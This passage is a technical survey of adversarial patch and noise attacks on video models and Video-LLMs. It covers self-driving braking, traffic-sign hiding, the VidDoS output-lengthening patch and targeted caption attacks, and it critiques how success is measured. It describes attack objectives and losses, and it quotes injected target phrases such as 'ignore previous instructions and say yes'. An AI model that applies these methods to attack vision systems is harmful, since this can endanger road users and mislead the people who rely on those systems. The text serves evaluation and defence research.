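### Ten frames, two attacks

Suppose a model checks ten frames, half a second apart, for a pedestrian who is visible in all of them. Two attacks each make it miss the pedestrian in eight frames.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | miss | miss | miss | miss | miss | miss | miss | miss | seen | seen | 8 |
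| Attack B | miss | miss | seen | miss | miss | miss | seen | miss | miss | miss | 3 |

Per-frame success is 80% for both attacks. What happens to the pedestrian depends on how the car uses the answers.

| Rule | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if the model sees a pedestrian in most frames | Never brakes | Never brakes |
| Brake until five frames in a row look clear | Stops braking at frame 5 | Keeps braking |
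| Brake after two sightings in a row | Brakes at frame 10 | Never brakes |
| Brake after one sighting | Brakes at frame 9 | Brakes at frame 3 |

Attack A has the longer run and is more dangerous under the second rule, but attack B is more dangerous under the third. Under the last rule, both attacks only delay the braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 56 metres before the first sighting under attack A and 14 metres under attack B.

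Per-frame success is the right measure when each frame counts on its own, as in software that tags single frames for a search index. Per-clip success fits a single decision about a whole video, such as whether to allow an upload. Run length matters when a system waits for repeated answers before it acts, or when the harm grows with the duration of the error. Run length has to be reported with the time between frames, because a run of eight frames lasts about four seconds at half-second intervals but only about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports run length separately from per-frame success, using 8 to 12 frames per trial at half-second intervals.

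### Systems that remember what they saw

Some commercial cars follow a rule much like the last one in the table. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed parked cars a traffic sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the cars past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds.

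To hide a sign from such a car, a printed patch must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A poster that fakes a sign needs to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach to the sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a detection. If f₁ to f_m are the per-frame success rates in these stretches, then

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

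chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

To hide a sign, an attack must succeed in every stretch, but to fake one it needs to succeed in only one. An attack that never works in the first of two stretches and always works in the second has an average per-frame success of 50%, yet it hides a sign 0% of the time and fakes one 100% of the time. If the success rate is 50% in each of five stretches, multiplying the rates gives a 3.1% chance of hiding a sign, while the chance of faking one is 96.9%. When Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to earlier hiding attacks, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

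Multiplying the rates assumes the stretches are independent, which the road tests give some reason to doubt. The team tried 30 combinations of car model, sign and hiding attack, with three drives each. Two combinations worked on every drive and the other 28 never worked. Independent stretches would produce mixed results more often. If an attack that works in one stretch is likely to work in the next, the formulas understate the success of hiding attacks and overstate that of fakes.

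Object-tracking software also retains information from earlier frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker that an attacker can defeat through the object detector only by fooling it for 60 frames in a row, and equates this with a per-frame success rate above 98.3%, or 59/60. If frames were independent, that rate would be too low, since it would produce an unbroken run of 60 only 36% of the time. An attack on the tracker's prediction of where the object will go next needed two or three frames on average. A short disturbance can therefore cause a lasting error if a later stage of the system carries its effect forward.

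### How sampling and pooling weaken a disturbance

A patch can affect the model only if it appears in a frame the model samples. With frames 14 seconds apart, as in the hour-long video mentioned earlier, a five-second patch has a 36% chance (5/14) of appearing in any of them. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) gives the chance of missing the altered frames as a reason why altering only certain frames may fail against Video-LLMs that sample differently. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) added full-frame noise only to the frames that Qwen3-VL would sample from a clip, and they note that a different sampling rate would select clean frames instead.

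Averaging weakens whatever gets through. Suppose that an altered frame shifts its own features by an amount Δ. If k of T frames carry the change and the model averages their features, the result shifts by

(k / T) × Δ

When a model averages features over 40 frames, altering one frame moves the average by 2.5% of that frame's own shift. If every frame is altered, shifts in unrelated directions largely cancel, and for 16 frames their average is about a quarter the size of a single shift (1/√16). A fixed patch tends to push every frame's features in a similar direction, so averaging removes much less of its effect.

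An experiment that added full-frame noise to clips fits the formula fairly well. In *FMM-Attack*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) varied the share of frames they altered when attacking Video-ChatGPT, an early Video-LLM that uses average pooling. GPT-3.5 then scored how closely each answer matched the correct one, on a scale up to 5.

| Frames altered | Answer score | Share of the full drop |
|---|---|---|
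| 0% | 3.20 | – |
| 20% | 2.75 | 29% |
| 40% | 2.62 | 37% |
| 60% | 2.22 | 63% |
| 80% | 2.00 | 77% |
| 100% | 1.64 | 100% |

Li and colleagues found that the damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of altered frames. The choice of frames hardly mattered. With 20% altered, the score was 2.75 for the frames with the most motion, 2.76 for consecutive frames and 2.78 for random ones. They describe the attack as effective with fewer than 20% of frames altered, but the model's answers were still better at 20% than with an entirely black video, which scored 2.50.

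### One altered frame

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) showed in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* that altering a single frame can fool an action classifier. They added full-frame noise to the first frames of 40-frame clips from UCF101. The classifier was a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier frames forward to later ones. It mislabelled 59.7% of the clips with one frame altered, 91.8% with four and 100% with eight. The fewer frames they altered, the stronger the noise had to be. Their measure of the average change per pixel rose from 0.07 with noise in all 40 frames to 1.93 with noise in one.

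The network also labelled each frame, and in the examples that Wei and colleagues show, these labels stayed wrong long after the noise had ended because the network's memory carried the error into clean frames. In one clip with eight altered frames, though, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again. The number of altered frames is therefore a different measure from the number of wrongly labelled frames, and an attack that alters few frames can cause many wrong labels.

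When Wei and colleagues altered the first 20 frames, they fooled two networks with long memories on 100% of clips, but fooled a network without a memory, which averaged the frames, on only 87.3%. Noise made for the averaging network fooled one of the long-memory networks, an LSTM, on 96.8% of clips, more often than it fooled the averaging network itself.

Averaging is not a reliable defence, however, because models rarely give all frames equal weight. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) added noise to one frame of 32-frame Kinetics-400 clips and found that the fooling rate depended on the frame's position. In the convolutional network I3D, every fourth frame was far more vulnerable than the rest. I3D's first layers reduce 32 frames to eight, and in each group of five frames the first filter gives one an average weight of 0.10 and the others 0.01 to 0.03. SlowFast, another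 convolutional network, has one branch that reads all the frames and one that reads every fourth, and its most vulnerable frames were exactly those that both branches read. A third network, ir-CSN, does not skip frames in its first layers, and its vulnerability varied much less from frame to frame.

Hwang and colleagues, who had full access to the models, altered only the most vulnerable frame in each clip, changing its pixels by at most 4 steps out of 255. This fooled I3D on 95% of clips, SlowFast on 90% and ir-CSN on 79%. These rates cannot be assumed to hold for patches, because a patch in a single frame would alter far fewer features than this noise. But sampling and pooling leave some frames more vulnerable than others, and a patch that stays on screen for the whole clip will appear in the most vulnerable ones.

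### A patch that makes the answer too long

VidDoS, which Tang and colleagues published in March 2026, uses such a patch, usually in the bottom-right corner, to make a Video-LLM generate far too much text. They trained the patch on one set of videos with full access to the model, then placed it unchanged in other videos.

A language model stops writing when it produces an end marker. If the chance of stopping were a constant p at every step, the average length would be 1/p tokens, so a 50% chance would give two tokens and a 0.2% chance would give 500. The VidDoS training objective rewards long, repetitive text. It penalises "Yes", "No" and the end marker as the first token, and the end marker for a number of steps after that. On dashcam clips from the BDDX dataset, Qwen3-VL-4B normally answered in 2.00 tokens and 0.16 seconds. With the patch, it wrote 394.6 tokens on average and took 15.57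 seconds.

An attack succeeds here if it makes the output longer and delays the response. The output needs no particular content, so a long text that begins with the right answer would count as much as a long false one. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the extra text produced by a related attack on still images. The share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.39% to 29.54% in the answers of Qwen3-VL, and from 8.07% to 65.81% in those of InternVL3, another open model.

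The average length of the answers does not show how often an attack works. Tang and colleagues cut off answers at 512 tokens and report an average of 172.6 for one setting. Every answer could have about 173 tokens, or a third could reach the limit while the rest stay at two tokens, in which case the patch does nothing on most clips. Xing and colleagues instead define attack success rate as the share of answers that reach the limit, which leaves out answers that get longer without reaching it. Their patches made the answers of the small captioning model BLIP-Large 48% longer, but with an average of 30 tokens and a limit of 512, at most 6% of the answers can have counted as successes.

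Ratios can also mislead. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video on BDDX, Tang and colleagues list a ratio of 5.15 for random noise, although the average answer grew only from 28.40 to 31.35 tokens. They probably computed a ratio for each clip and then averaged the ratios. For example, if two clean answers have 2 and 50 tokens and noise swaps their lengths, the average length stays at 26 tokens, but the ratios are 25 and 0.04, which average about 12.5. The VidDoS patch similarly has a ratio of 67.13 on this model, although the average answer under the patch, 333.50 tokens, is only 11.7 times the clean average.

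Their headline figure for delay is that latency rises by more than 15 times, but this matches the number of seconds added for Qwen3-VL. Its latency rises from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, an increase of 15.41 seconds, or a factor of about 97.

### Delays that add up

In a continuous stream, one slow answer can hold up the next. Tang and colleagues model a system that must finish each answer before it starts another. If requests arrive every Δt seconds and answer t takes r_t seconds to produce, the total delay is

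D_t = r_t + max(0, D_{t−1} − Δt)

Suppose that requests arrive every 10 seconds and that the patch is in view for three of them, each of which takes 15.57 seconds to process. Their answers arrive after delays of 15.57, 21.14 and 26.71 seconds. Once the patch disappears, processing again takes 0.16 seconds per request, but the backlog still delays the next two answers by 16.87 and 7.03 seconds. The harm continues after the patch is gone, as it did with the recurrent networks, although here the model itself is back to normal.

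Tang and colleagues count a safety violation when the delay leaves the driver less than 2.72 seconds to take control. Whether this happens depends as much on the design of the system as on the model. A system that discards old requests doesn't build up a backlog, and one that needs only "yes" or "no" could cut off the answer after a few tokens. Open-ended answers are harder to protect. On still images, Xing and colleagues found that a penalty on repeated words made Qwen3-VL's answers under attack 45% shorter, but it also changed 94 of 100 clean answers.

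### What the length depends on

Tang and colleagues varied one feature of the attack at a time on Qwen3-VL-4B and BDDX. The default setup uses a 96-by-96-pixel patch in a fixed corner, with 16 frames.

| Setting | Tokens | Added seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Default patch | 172.6 | 6.74 |
| 48 by 48 pixels | 94.5 | 3.83 |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 307.8 | 11.92 |
| 8 frames | 371.4 | 14.71 |
| Random position | 104.2 | 4.16 |
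| Bounded noise, no pixel replacement | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| No penalty on short first answers | 134.7 | 5.23 |
| No penalty on ending early | 169.2 | 6.63 |
| Neither penalty | 58.2 | 2.26 |

Bounded noise left the answers at their clean length of two tokens, so the strength of the change seems essential. Position matters less, since the patch kept 60% of its effect on length when placed at random. Larger patches worked better, but from the smallest patch to the largest, the area grew 22-fold and the output only about threefold. On still images, Xing and colleagues found no steady growth with patch size. Patches covering 1%, 3% and 10% of the picture lengthened Qwen3-VL's answers by 69%, 111% and 88%. They had to search for their patches by trial and error, and a larger patch has more pixels to search.

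The effect of the frame count is harder to explain. Halving it from 16 to 8 more than doubled the output, although the patch covered the same share of every frame. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer frames relies more on the patch. When Zhang and colleagues optimised full-frame noise to make Qwen3-VL produce a chosen answer, the attack also grew weaker at higher sampling rates, perhaps because every extra frame adds evidence of the real scene. When they instead optimised the noise to make the visual features resemble those of another video, the success rate varied by less than 8% between 0.5 and 4 frames a second. VidDoS also optimises the text output and was also weaker with more frames, but two frame counts are too few to establish a trend.

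The patch transferred well between driving datasets but poorly to other videos. A patch trained for LLaVA-NeXT-Video on BDDX led to answers of 486.55 tokens on D²-City, another dashcam collection, but only 63.0 on VideoSimpleQA, a set of general video questions. The same model produced 89.4 tokens on clean VideoSimpleQA clips in the main experiment, so by that comparison the transferred patch did not lengthen the answers. "Universal" therefore means that one patch works across many similar videos.

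### Counts that do not match

For Qwen3-VL-4B on BDDX, Tang and colleagues report three different lengths: 394.6 tokens in the main comparison, 172.6 for the default patch in the table above, and 487.25 in a test of how randomness in the model's choice of words affects the attack. All three come from runs without this randomness, and Tang and colleagues do not explain the differences. The figures are probably not misprints, because the added time is about 0.039 seconds per token in each case. The runs may have used different patches, clips or frame counts.

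The largest of these figures is 2.8 times the smallest. Among the variations in the table, only bounded noise and the removal of both penalties changed the output by a larger factor. If retraining the patch can cause a gap of this size, a single run per setting cannot show that a corner is better than a random position. The difference between 172.6 and 169.2 tokens, which Tang and colleagues call a significant drop, is almost no evidence of what the penalty on ending early does.

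The transfer test has the same problem. In that test, patches evaluated on the dataset they were trained on reached the 512-token limit on BDDX and VideoSimpleQA, but the same model averaged 333.50 and 352.15 tokens in the main comparison. The clean times are also inconsistent. For Qwen3-VL on VideoSimpleQA, the main table gives a clean time of 1.22 seconds, but its random noise result of 3.56 seconds, with an overhead of −0.09, implies a clean time of 3.65 seconds.

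None of this puts the main effect in doubt, since every version shows an increase from two tokens to well over a hundred. Its cause is less certain, because the main comparison has no control patch, only random noise that changes every pixel slightly. *Off the Rails* (2026) includes a control patch for driving planners, models that choose a car's path. On one driving log, a randomly textured patch had a 100% attack success rate against one of four planners, but the collision rate did not change. In Xing and colleagues' still-image experiments, plain random search made Qwen3-VL reach the length limit on 63.3% of images, compared with 95.8% for their full method. Clean answers there already had about 400 tokens, so the limit was easier to reach than from a two-token "yes".

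Tang and colleagues tested only open models with 4 or 7 billion parameters, to which they had full access. Larger models may be harder to attack. Xing and colleagues, who could see only the finished answers, got 92.32% of images to reach the limit within 500 queries on a Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters, but only 35.60% on one with 32 billion. With more queries, they still more than doubled the length of the largest model's answers. They also lengthened the answers of three commercial models, including ChatGPT-5, by 37.6% to 81.5% with at most 500 queries per service.

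## Captions that change and captions that match the attacker's target

VidDoS succeeds if the answer gets longer, whatever the extra text contains. In attacks on captions, the content matters, and two outcomes can count as success. An attack causes drift if the output differs from the model's output on the clean clip, and it achieves delivery if the output contains what the attacker chose. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that many published success rates mix the two.

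### Four captions of one clip

Suppose a model captions the clean dishwashing clip "a man washes dishes in a sink", and an attacker wants "a man plays billiards in a bar". The table shows four possible outputs under attack. The overlap columns give the share of the output's words, and then of its two-word sequences, that also occur in the sentence it is compared with.

| Output under attack | Overlap with clean caption | Overlap with target | Contains "billiards" | Drift | Delivery |
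|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: "a man washes dishes in a sink" | 7/7, 6/6 | 4/7, 2/6 | No | No | No |
| Incoherent: "sink dishes a in washes man a" | 7/7, 0/6 | 4/7, 0/6 | No | Yes | No |
| Fluent but wrong: "a dog runs on a sandy beach" | 2/7, 0/6 | 2/7, 0/6 | No | Yes | No |
| Target: "a man plays billiards in a bar" | 4/7, 2/6 | 7/7, 6/6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

BLEU, a score from machine translation, combines these shares for sequences of one to four words. Including longer sequences penalizes the incoherent caption, which has all the right words but no matching pairs of adjacent words. But BLEU multiplies the four shares, so without a correction for zeros, all three changed captions score 0 against the clean caption. The shares for shorter sequences are also misleading, because the target has more words in common with the clean caption than the dog caption does. An attack that produced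 the target exactly would therefore look weaker than one that missed it and produced the dog caption.

CIDEr, a score made for captions, compares the output with several human captions and gives little weight to phrases common to many captions, such as "a man". It still depends on shared wording, and "Someone is cleaning plates" shares no words with the clean caption even though it describes the clip correctly.

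Keyword matching finds the delivery in the last row, but it would miss "a man shoots pool" and accept "nobody is playing billiards". A language model judge can handle both cases, but its answer depends on the question. If researchers ask it only whether two captions differ, it should answer yes for each of the last three rows. To measure delivery, they have to ask separately about the target and check the judge's answers.

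### Pushing a captioner towards a sentence

A captioner generates one token at a time, so the probability of a whole sentence is a product of many probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

log P(S | x) = log P(w₁ | x) + log P(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log P(w_k | x, w₁, …, w_{k−1})

Here x is the altered picture or clip, and S is the target sentence with the tokens w₁ to w_k. The attacker changes the patch to increase this sum. Suppose "plays" has a probability of 0.01 after "a man", and the other six words of the target have 0.9 each. The whole sentence has a probability of about 0.005. If the patch raises "plays" to 0.9, that probability rises to about 0.48. Most of the gain comes from target words that don't match the picture.

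Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *CAPatch*, used a variant that works with the model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. For each word of the target, the loss is

max(highest score of any other word − score of the target word, −1)

If "washes" scores 8 and "plays" scores 5, the loss for this word is 3. Once "plays" reaches 9, the loss is −1 and cannot fall further, so the optimisation shifts to words that are still outscored.

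A low loss does not guarantee that the model will produce the target caption, because both methods compute each step as if the model had already written the target's earlier words. In actual use, the model continues from its own words, so if it starts with "a dog", the attacker's work on "a man plays" may be wasted. A model that always picks the top-scoring word will reproduce the target exactly if each target word scores highest at its step. A model that picks words at random according to their probabilities will produce all seven words in only 48% of runs, even if each has a probability of 0.9.

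### A patch on a jacket

Zhang and colleagues first tested patches built only to fool an image classifier. They added the patches to 1,000 still images and ran a captioner that used the same image encoder. With a "bus" patch, 40.4% of the captions mentioned a bus, and with a "bird" patch, 32.1% mentioned a bird. One caption read "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass". The captions still described much of the original scene, and words such as "person" and "man" disappeared from only about 11% of them.

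They then optimised patches against three whole captioners, older systems that pair an image encoder with a recurrent network. Besides the loss on the caption, they added a term that draws the captioner's attention to the patch when it generates nouns, verbs and other content words. They show this term's effect on a picture of people walking down a street with umbrellas. All three patches had the same target caption, "A bird is flying over a body of water".

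| Attention term | Caption | Unrelated to the scene | Mentions a bird | Mentions no person | Exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "A man is flying a kite in the water" | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Moderate | "A bird is flying over a body of water" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive | "A bird is flying over a bird" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

One, two or all three of these captions count as successes, depending on the definition. Zhang and colleagues used two measures. "Keyword hiding" succeeds if the caption no longer contains words for people, which they tested on about 2,000 images whose clean captions had such words. "Caption makeover" succeeds if the caption is completely irrelevant to the picture, but they also describe the goal as producing a chosen caption, and they do not explain how they counted makeovers. The makeover rate could therefore measure how often the caption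 became irrelevant, how often it matched the chosen one, or something in between.

In the digital tests, the patch measured 150 by 150 pixels on a still image of 600 by 600, or 6.25% of the area. The average makeover rate was 80.1% over six target captions and three captioners. It ranged from 41.7% for a sentence about elephants to 98.4% for one about a cat on a bench. A random-noise control had a makeover rate of 0.0% on all three captioners and hid people in 2.8% to 4.3% of captions, so the optimised pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect. Larger patches were much more effective. For one target, the makeover rates were between 16.2% and 50.9% when the patch covered 2.8% of the image, and between 89.1% and 99.0% when it covered 11.1%.

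Zhang and colleagues built a patch on one captioner and tested whether it transferred to others with the same type of encoder. On average, it hid people, which meant removing one word from the caption, in 70.1% of cases, but it achieved a makeover, which meant replacing the whole sentence, in only 31.3%.

For the physical tests, four volunteers wore a printed patch of 30 by 30 centimetres, which filled about 5% of the picture. Zhang and colleagues filmed each for five seconds at 30 frames a second and captioned the frames with an image captioner. These are therefore patch results on real clips, but not on a video model. The average makeover rate of 73.1% hides a strong dependence on resolution:

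| Resolution | Caption makeover | Keyword hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 360p | 16.7% | 76.8% |
| 480p | 68.9% | 86.5% |
| 720p | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| 1080p | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| 4K | 95.4% | 100.0% |

The filmed tests have no control patch and no footage without a patch. This matters most for keyword hiding at 360p, because a captioner might fail to name a person at that resolution even without the patch. The digital test avoided this problem by using only images in which the captioner had named a person before the attack.

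Zhang and colleagues call these attacks "continuous", but they report the share of frames in which an attack succeeds, not how many frames in a row it succeeds. At 94.5%, about eight of the 150 frames in a clip have a caption that does not count as a makeover. Whether those frames reveal the wearer depends on how the system uses the captions, as with the braking rules above.

### A target sentence or a target word

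The captioners in CAPatch date from before transformers became standard in the field. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a transformer-based captioner for still images, with full access to the model. BLIP divides a 384 by 384 picture into 576 squares. (Parekh counts 577, which probably includes a summary token that doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.) The attack finds the squares that receive the most attention across a batch of photographs and optimises their content so that BLIP generates "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. It then places the same content in the same squares of every new picture. The squares need not be next to each other, so this is a patch in several pieces.

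Parekh reports that seven squares, covering about 1.2% of the picture, succeed on average 94% of the time for harmless words, 96% for offensive words and 95% for offensive slang. The rates for fewer squares are less certain. With three squares, the reported averages for the same groups are 52%, 61% and 46%, but the rates listed for individual words average 46%, 45% and 34%. Each word was tested on 50 images, so chance alone could shift a rate of 94% by several points.

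Parekh describes this as generating "arbitrary target captions" but does not define success, and the examples suggest that a caption need not match the whole target. The target for one picture was "a picture of a bottle", and BLIP's caption was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". If this counts as a success, the success rate measures how often one word from the target appears. The rest of the caption may still describe the photograph accurately.

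Parekh reports no control with random squares, which would be useful for some words. The target words were harmless ones that supposedly do not occur in the captions of COCO, the photo collection used for the test. But bottles and cakes are among the objects that COCO was built to show, so a few captions could mention them without any attack. This explanation fails for rarer words such as "eschew" and "embonpoint", which BLIP would hardly ever use to describe a photograph. Each appeared in 94% of cases, so these two words are the best evidence that the squares make BLIP produce chosen content.

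Parekh also argues that slang could get offensive captions past a moderation filter. The experiments show that BLIP generates the slang, but they do not test its captions against a filter, so they do not show whether the attack would achieve its purpose on a real platform.

### Noise attacks on video

Attacks on video captions began with full-frame noise. In *Adversarial Video Captioning*, Adari, Garcia and Butler (2019) adapted Show and Fool, an attack on still-image captioners, and made a video captioner produce chosen sentences. Their best reported result was a cosine similarity of 0.981 between output and target.

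Later work on Video-LLMs mostly measures whether answers are still correct. The attack by Li and colleagues on Video-ChatGPT, described above, produced some answers that were fluent but wrong and others that were garbled, such as a long string of sixes and full stops. A user would notice the garbled answers at once. Random noise and blank videos caused no garbling, so it seems to be specific to the attack.

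Li and colleagues scored the answers with both BLEU and a judge, which use different criteria for damage. The table shows their results on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips.

| Input | BLEU | Judged correct by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean clip | 0.386 | 62% |
| Clip with random noise | 0.411 | 58% |
| All-white video | 0.397 | 48% |
| All-black video | 0.355 | 46% |
| Clip with attack noise | 0.324 | 36% |

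The judge accepted far fewer answers for an all-white video than for the real clip, yet the answers for the white video had a higher BLEU score. This is probably because answers repeat the wording of the question, which raises the score even when the one word that matters is wrong. The model still guessed nearly half the answers correctly from blank videos. Losing the picture altogether would account for more than half of the attack's effect.

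The choice of judge also affects the measured drop in accuracy. On another dataset, ActivityNet, GPT-3.5 accepted 50% of the clean answers and 20% of those given after the attack, while GPT-4 accepted 33% and 13%. Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and 20 with GPT-4, but the number of accepted answers fell by about 60% with both, so the relative drop was more stable here than the difference in accuracy.

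Li and colleagues give much less evidence that their attack can make a model produce the output the attacker wants. They describe a targeted version that imitates the features of another video, and illustrate it with a single example in which the model's answer closely resembles its answer for the other video.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, did not need access to the models they attacked. They made the noise with BLIP-2, a model for still images, and applied it to clips that they then gave to four Video-LLMs. They define the attack success rate as the share of previously correct answers that GPT-4o-mini marks as wrong after the attack. It averaged 57.98% on MSVD-QA and 60.76% on a similar dataset, MSRVTT-QA. (The paper's abstract gives 58.26% for the latter, but the rates for the four models average 60.76%.)

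Their tables also show that this measure can be high even when an attack does not reduce accuracy. One of the weaker attacks had a success rate of 30.84% against Video-LLaMA on MSRVTT-QA, yet the model's accuracy rose from 31.42% to 32.58%. If both figures cover the same questions, the model answered about 314 of every 1,000 correctly on clean clips. The noise made about 97 of these answers wrong, but about 108 others went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from randomness in the model or the judge, and those would also occur between two runs on the same clean clip. The attack by Huang and colleagues had a much higher success rate on the same model, 78.95%, and left it with an accuracy of 10.68%.

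*CAVALRY-V* extends the evidence on noise added to clips to two commercial models. A judge scored their answers to a range of questions about videos. With the noise, the average score fell from 1.88 to 1.70 for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 1.59 to 1.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or by about 10% and 13%. The headline figure of 22.8% compares the attack's damage with that of the next best attack, averaged over seven models, so it is not a success rate or a drop in score. On GPT-4.1 Mini, this attack lowered the score by 0.18 and the next best by 0.17. In one example, the noise led a model to call a Mercedes a Fiat, but the model still explained correctly what a non-Newtonian fluid is, which did not require the video.

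*Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that also tests only whether captions are correct. It adds adversarial noise to key frames and scores the resulting captions with BLEU, CIDEr, two similar measures and a language-model judge. It also ranks 23 models by their resistance to such noise across captioning and classification. The top three were open models with 7 billion parameters, and the five commercial models placed between 6th and 18th.

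These experiments cannot show whether a patch in a clip could make a commercial model of late 2026 write what an attacker wants. CAPatch and CaptionFool used patches, but on image captioners to which the attackers had full access. The noise tests used commercial models, but these date from 2025 or earlier, and the attackers did not try to produce a chosen caption.

### When nearly every answer changes

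Liu and Lao checked the same answers for change and for a match with the attacker's target. Their attack added noise across whole still images, but the same measurement problems arise with patches and video clips.

The researchers chose seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com", "tell me your card number" and "ignore previous instructions and say yes". For each phrase, they optimised a picture to make a group of two, three or four open models output it, whatever the question. A ready-made network called AnyAttack then converted the picture into faint noise that changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. They added this noise to three photographs and four screenshots or scanned documents, and asked each model in the group 15 harmless questions about each image, with and without the noise. Seven phrases, seven images, nine combinations of group and model, and 15 questions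 give 6,615 pairs of answers.

To measure drift, a program calculates

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both answers

and counts an answer as changed if the similarity is below 0.85. For two answers of 400 characters, this means that more than 60 characters in each have no match. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also rated how much the content had changed and whether anything related to the target had appeared.

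| Model | Pairs | Text changed | Substantial change, by judge | Any delivery | Verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% | 0.091% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% | 0% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.756% | 0.030% |

Drift was about 90 times as common as delivery of any kind when drift was measured by the text comparison (66.4% against 0.756%), and about 60 times as common when it was measured by the judge's stricter rating.

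BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the pairs and never drifted, while the other three models drifted in 99.5% of cases. The average drift rate of 66.4% is therefore not representative of any of the four models, and it would have been higher for the same attack with fewer BLIP-2 pairs.

A rate so close to 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two clean answers would differ. If the models choose words with some randomness, two descriptions of the same photograph can easily score below 0.85. Even without randomness, a tiny change in the input can alter one early word and with it the rest of the answer. The results for Qwen2-VL-2B suggest that much of the measured drift is of this kind, because every answer changed but the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%. The main comparison pairs each attacked answer with one clean answer, so it cannot separate the effect of the attack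 from ordinary variation. If 95% of clean answers also differed from each other, the 99.5% rate would be almost no evidence that the attack had an effect. It would help to repeat the questions on the clean image and to run them again with random noise of the same strength as the attack.

BLIP-2's result of exactly zero is just as odd, since BLIP-2 was in every group of models used to optimise the attack. Liu and Lao suggest three possible causes: AnyAttack may lose the part of the signal that affects BLIP-2, BLIP-2 may filter out the noise when it shrinks the image and condenses it into 32 tokens, or the other models may have dominated the optimisation. They say they haven't tested which is right. Noise that Huang and colleagues optimised on BLIP-2's own features, with the same limit, disturbed four other models. This doesn't show that BLIP-2's own answers would change, but it is a reason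 not to assume the model is immune to noise in general. A simpler possibility is that BLIP-2's answers in this setup hardly depended on the image. Asking it the same question about two different photographs would test this.

### What counts as delivery

Of the 50 cases of delivery, the judge rated 2 as verbatim or nearly so, 17 as containing a related phrase and 31 as containing only a trace of the theme. The 2 cases in the first group involve the same screenshot of computer code and the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the one Liu and Lao describe in detail, they asked the model to extract all text from the screenshot. It described a web browser instead of a code editor and included the address www.example.com. This address is most of the target phrase, but it is also the standard placeholder web address, so a model might well produce it when wrongly describing a browser.

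The weaker cases are even harder to attribute to the attacker's target. For the target "tell me your card number", DeepSeek-VL described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number. For the target about a stolen election, a photograph was described as a collage of text snippets with the word "PRESIDENT". A model that an attack has caused to misread a bill is likely to use some payment vocabulary whatever the target. Swapping the targets would be a good control. If noise made for the election phrase produced "account number" on the same bill just as often, the card-number noise would have had no target-specific effect on that wording.

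Liu and Lao conclude that delivery clusters on screenshots and documents, but their counts support this only for the stronger cases. They report that the confirmed and partial cases in their curated set are all on screenshots. Across all 50 cases, the rate is nearly the same for the four screenshots and documents (0.77%) as for the three photographs (0.74%).

The judge is another source of uncertainty. Liu and Lao write that they checked it against a "human labeller", but this labeller was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

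κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 95% of answers and chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. On 100 pairs, the two models reached a kappa of 0.64 for drift. They reached 0.77 for delivery after Liu and Lao added ten known cases of delivery to the sample. DeepSeek missed two borderline cases that Claude had accepted. Both models may share blind spots that only a person could reveal. The sample is also too small to show reliably how often the judge overlooks delivery, which is rare. If the judge overlooked it in 1% of all pairs, the true rate would be more than twice the reported one, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about one such case.

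Even a doubled rate would be far below the 94% in CaptionFool. The two attacks differ in almost every respect, including the models, the kind of change and the rule for success. The most important difference may be that Parekh optimised the altered squares directly on the model under attack, while Liu and Lao passed their signal through AnyAttack, which was not built to carry a particular phrase. They suspect AnyAttack erases the details. Their low rate is evidence about this way of making noise, and a more direct attack on the same models could succeed far more often.

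## Similarity to a target description: how it is computed and read

Liu and Lao asked a judge about delivery, but many studies instead report how similar the answer is to a target description, the sentence the attacker wants the output to resemble. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the answer and the target description. Researchers developed this measure on still images, mostly for attacks with full-frame noise. It depends only on text, so it works the same way for a Video-LLM's description of a clip.

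### From two sentences to one score

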